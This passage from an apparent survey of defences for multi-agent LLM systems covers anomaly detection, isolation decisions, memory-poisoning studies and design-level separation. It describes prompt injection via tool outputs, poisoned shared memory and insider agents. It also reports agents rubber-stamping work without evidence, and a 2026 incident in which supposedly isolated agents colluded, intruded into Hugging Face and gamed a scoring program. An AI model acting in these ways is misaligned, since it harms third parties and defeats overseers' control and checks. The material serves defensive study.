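4. A second network, trained only on normal runs, tries to reconstruct the resulting vectors for each agent and for the whole group. A large error means that the message has led to an unusual state.
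5. If any error exceeds its threshold, SAIGuard blocks a message from outside the group. If the message came from another agent, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again.

The simulation runs no language models, so it gives only a rough idea of how the agents would react. SAIGuard sets each threshold at the median error in normal runs plus about 4.4 times the typical distance from that median. If the median is 0.10 and the typical distance is 0.02, the threshold is about 0.19.

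Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard in groups of eight agents with three attack instances, arranged as chains, trees, stars or random graphs. The table gives average attack success rates. XG-Guard had the lowest average among the six other methods they tested, all of which isolate agents after detecting them.

| Attack | No defence | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
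| Manipulated tools | 54.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.2% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Messages altered in transit | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

Average task accuracy was 63.8% without a defence, 80.1% with XG-Guard and 89.8% with SAIGuard. SAIGuard's advantage in reducing attack success was mostly against memory-poisoning attacks.

These results mainly show that SAIGuard can block attacks. When it detected a malicious prompt, it replaced the prompt with a harmless one, so the targeted agent never became compromised. Asking the sender to rewrite a message also assumes that the sender is honest and that someone else altered the message. A compromised sender would write another false message, perhaps one that is harder to detect.

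### When isolation is worthwhile

An operator can use the previous section's rule for flagging an agent to decide when to isolate it. Isolation is justified when p × H exceeds (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability that the agent is compromised, H is the harm that isolation would prevent, and C is the harm from losing an honest agent. In that section's example, with 95 true alarms to 4,995 false ones, H must be more than about 53 times C.

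Both H and C depend on the measure. Suppose a compromised agent would do harm worth 100. Holding its messages for checking would prevent 80 of that and cost 1 if the agent is honest. Replacing the agent would prevent all 100 but cost 40 if it is honest. The table gives the expected net benefit, pH − (1 − p)C, for the probabilities that the same example gave after one, two and three independent positive tests:

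| Probability of compromise | Hold its messages | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | +0.5 | −37 |
| 27% | +21 | −2 |
| 87% | +69 | +82 |

After a single flag, the operator should hold the agent's messages but not replace the agent, since replacing it this early would do more harm than good on average. Holding messages gives the operator time for further tests, and the operator can lift the hold if the agent passes them, so reversible measures should usually come first. If an agent is about to do something irreversible, such as sending money or publishing a file, the harm may be complete before the next test. The operator should hold such actions at the first sign of trouble, even while letting ordinary messages through.

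Holding messages helps only if someone actually checks them. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents that each did ten tasks and judged the other's work after every one. The rule let an agent accept the other's work only after reading its full log, but the log was too long to send. The work was right about 87% of the time, so agents that followed the rule were repeatedly told that they had been wrong to reject it. They soon started accepting work without evidence. With Qwen3.6-27B, both agents did so in 65.0% of episodes.

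An agent that checks held messages would face even stronger pressure if 98% of alarms were false. Luo and colleagues reduced the rate to 1.0% by training the agents with a reward based on whether the evidence had arrived, instead of whether an unsupported guess was right.

#### An agent with a unique role

Isolating an agent disrupts the system most when no other agent can do its job. If the flagged agent is the only one that can read a company's accounts, isolating it may stop all the work, so the operator should be more than about 50% sure that it is compromised before isolating it.

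The operator can instead keep the agent working under closer control, for example by having a second agent compare its reports with the accounts. A clean spare that can take over quickly also lowers C, but the operator has to prepare it before the alarm.

Automatic isolation gives an attacker another way to do harm. As the previous section explained, a compromised agent that lies persuasively can make honest agents look like the outliers. If it does this to the only agent that can read the accounts, the system will isolate that agent and stop any work that needs the accounts.

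### Why removal is not repair

Honest agents can keep false beliefs after the compromised agent that spread them is removed. In the averaging model from an earlier section, a compromised agent pulled three honest agents' estimates from the true value of 10 down to about 2.4 in five rounds. If the operator then removes the compromised agent, the other three all hold the same estimate, so further averaging won't change it.

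Agents that give half their weight to their original estimates recover once the attacker is gone. They return to 10, the solution to x = 5 + 0.5x. Similarly, after removing an attacker, the operator should send language-model agents back to the source documents, because continuing the discussion may only reinforce the false claim.

The attacker's words can also remain in an agent's context, the text it rereads at each step. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) planted hidden instructions in the tool outputs of undefended agents. In tasks with four tool calls, the attack succeeded 60.5% of the time when the instruction entered at the first call, 15.4% at the second and 5.9% at the third. They explain that an early instruction has more chances to work because the agent rereads it before every later decision. An instruction from a compromised teammate would presumably persist in the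 same way after the teammate is removed.

#### Insider memory poisoning

Shared memory can preserve a falsehood even longer, because agents may read it in later tasks. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) tested teams of three agents that store records of their work and consult similar ones before each new task. One agent is an insider with no direct access to the memory. It helps the team answer earlier questions correctly but adds misleading guidance about a later one. The team succeeds, so the guidance goes into memory as part of a successful record.

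Ahn and Chang used two kinds of memory. The basic one stores whole records of successful tasks and retrieves the three most similar to the current task. G-Memory, an existing system, organises past work more selectively and draws general lessons from it. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (reasoning), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedMCQA (medical exams).

The table shows how often the team switched from a right answer to the attacker's chosen wrong one. All the agents ran the small model gpt-5.4-nano. When the attacker was absent for the final question, an honest agent took its place.

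| Memory and questions | Clean memory, attacker present | Poisoned memory, attacker replaced | Poisoned memory, attacker present | Poisoned memory, attacker present, after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% | 15.7% |
| Basic, TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% | 45.8% |
| Basic, MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% | 67.2% |
| G-Memory, MMLU-Pro | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 7.4% |
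| G-Memory, TruthfulQA | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% | 17.7% |
| G-Memory, MedMCQA | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% | 27.6% |

After an honest agent replaced the attacker, the attack kept 62% to 76% of its success with the basic memory and 41% to 47% with G-Memory. The attack also succeeded less often overall with G-Memory, partly because the team retrieved a poisoned record in just over half of cases.

The honest agents mostly rejected the false guidance when the attacker stated it directly, but often followed it when they found it in a record of past success. In one medical case, an honest agent noted the evidence for the right answer but still followed the record. Ahn and Chang attribute this to agents treating a team's success as evidence for everything in the record, when it is evidence only for the final answer.

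The audit helped least with medical questions, perhaps because an auditor can't easily check specialist claims from a transcript. Even these results are optimistic, because Ahn and Chang counted an attack as failed if the auditor flagged any of the tasks involved, which assumes that every flag leads to a complete repair. On the other hand, their attacker knew the later question in advance, and many real attackers would not.

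#### Tracing and undoing contaminated records

Ahn and Chang call for checks on where each statement came from before a team reuses it, but they didn't test such a defence. A reasonable procedure for repairing a shared memory would be:

1. Freeze the records. The memory stops accepting new records from the suspect and supplying old ones that it contributed to.
2. Date the compromise. If the logs don't show when it began, all of the agent's records are suspect.
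3. Trace the influence. The operator marks every record the agent contributed to, then every later record or output that drew on a marked one.
4. Check the marked claims. Agents that haven't read them compare them with the original sources. The operator restores the claims that pass and deletes the rest.
5. Reset the agents that read false claims. They start again with a clean context and redo the affected work.
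6. Correct the effects outside the system, for example by cancelling orders, changing leaked passwords and telling people who received false information.

Tracing requires a log of which agents contributed to each record and which earlier records they had read. Even then, the number of suspect records can grow quickly. Suppose 5% of records are suspect and each new record draws on three older ones at random. About 14% of the new records will then be suspect because they draw on at least one suspect record (1 − 0.95³). If each later set of records draws only on the set before it, 37% of the next set will be suspect, and 75% of the one after that. Most of these suspect records probably contain nothing false, so deleting them all would waste much honest work.

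Restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack is simpler, but it loses everything the team has learned since and requires knowing reliably when the attack began. General lessons are harder to repair than individual records, because deleting a poisoned record may leave in place a lesson that a system like G-Memory has derived from it.

### Separation from the start

Designers can also limit what agents can do to each other before anyone raises an alarm. This avoids false alarms, but the limits burden the system in every task, including the many with no attacker.

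AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, separates an agent from the text its tools return. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the information it wants back, such as names and email addresses. A temporary worker agent extracts that information from the tool's output. The main agent receives only the worker's result, and only if a program can read it as structured data.

The worker may need to use other tools. Before it calls one that could change something, such as by sending an email, another model decides whether the call fits the user's request. That model never sees the tool's output, so text hidden there can't mislead it. If it refuses the call, AgentSys removes anything that looks like an instruction from the output, and the worker tries again.

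On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions, AgentSys cut attack success from 30.66% to 0.78%. Separation alone, without the check on tool calls or the cleaning step, cut it to 2.19%. When an attacker kept refining its instructions to get past AgentSys, the success rate was 2.06% overall and 6.94% in the banking tasks. With no attack, agents completed 64.4% of tasks with AgentSys and 63.5% without it, but they used about four times as many tokens with it. Stricter separation can leave far more tasks unfinished. Two other systems in the same comparison stopped every attack but completed only 6% and 30% of tasks when nobody attacked.

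AgentSys protects against hidden instructions in tool outputs, which is a different threat from a compromised teammate. The program that checks the worker's result can reject badly formed data but can't verify that the data are true. If a compromised worker reports a bank balance of 500 when it is really 50, the false balance will pass the check and reach the main agent as long as it is correctly formatted.

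In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026), a manager gives each part of a job to ten agents with the same role. The agents answer independently, so a compromised agent can't persuade the others. An aggregation rule called SecMAS then chooses one answer without trying to identify the compromised agent.

SecMAS converts each answer into a vector and measures how similar it is to the others. With ten agents, of which at most two are assumed to be attackers, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the six answers most like it, and SecMAS selects the answer with the highest score. Two attackers can give matching answers, but the other five answers counted in each attacker's score must come from honest agents.

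Wang and colleagues made two of the ten agents malicious in one group for each task. Attacks succeeded in up to 100% of cases against other aggregation rules, but almost never against SecMAS. SecMAS's results held even against an attacker that knew its aggregation rule and the honest agents' answers, and refined its own answers against a copy of the system.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. If every honest answer has a similarity above 0.95 to the correct one, the theorem guarantees a similarity of only about 0.49 for the answer SecMAS chooses. Texts with opposite meanings can also be quite similar by this measure. Using ten agents for each role takes roughly ten times as many model calls as using one. SecMAS also does not protect the manager.

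Separating agents by design also makes it easier to isolate one later. If ten agents can do the same job, losing one has little effect on the system, so the operator can remove a suspect on weaker evidence. If agents never read each other's answers, a removed agent will not have misled the others in its group, although its answers may still have reached the manager or the shared memory.

### When separated agents communicate

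Separation fails if agents can communicate in ways the designer didn't intend. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation communicated with each other, although they were supposed to be isolated, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

The incident did not begin with a known compromised agent. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of the August reports, no human directed the intrusion, and METR found that the agents were trying to make the evaluation's scoring program pass unsolvable tasks. OpenAI lists unauthorised communication and agents adopting goals from one another among the causes.

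A detector that looks for one unusual agent could easily miss behaviour that hundreds share, and removing any single agent would probably not have stopped the rest. Operators therefore need to test whether supposedly isolated agents can reach each other, and to have a way to stop the whole group at once.
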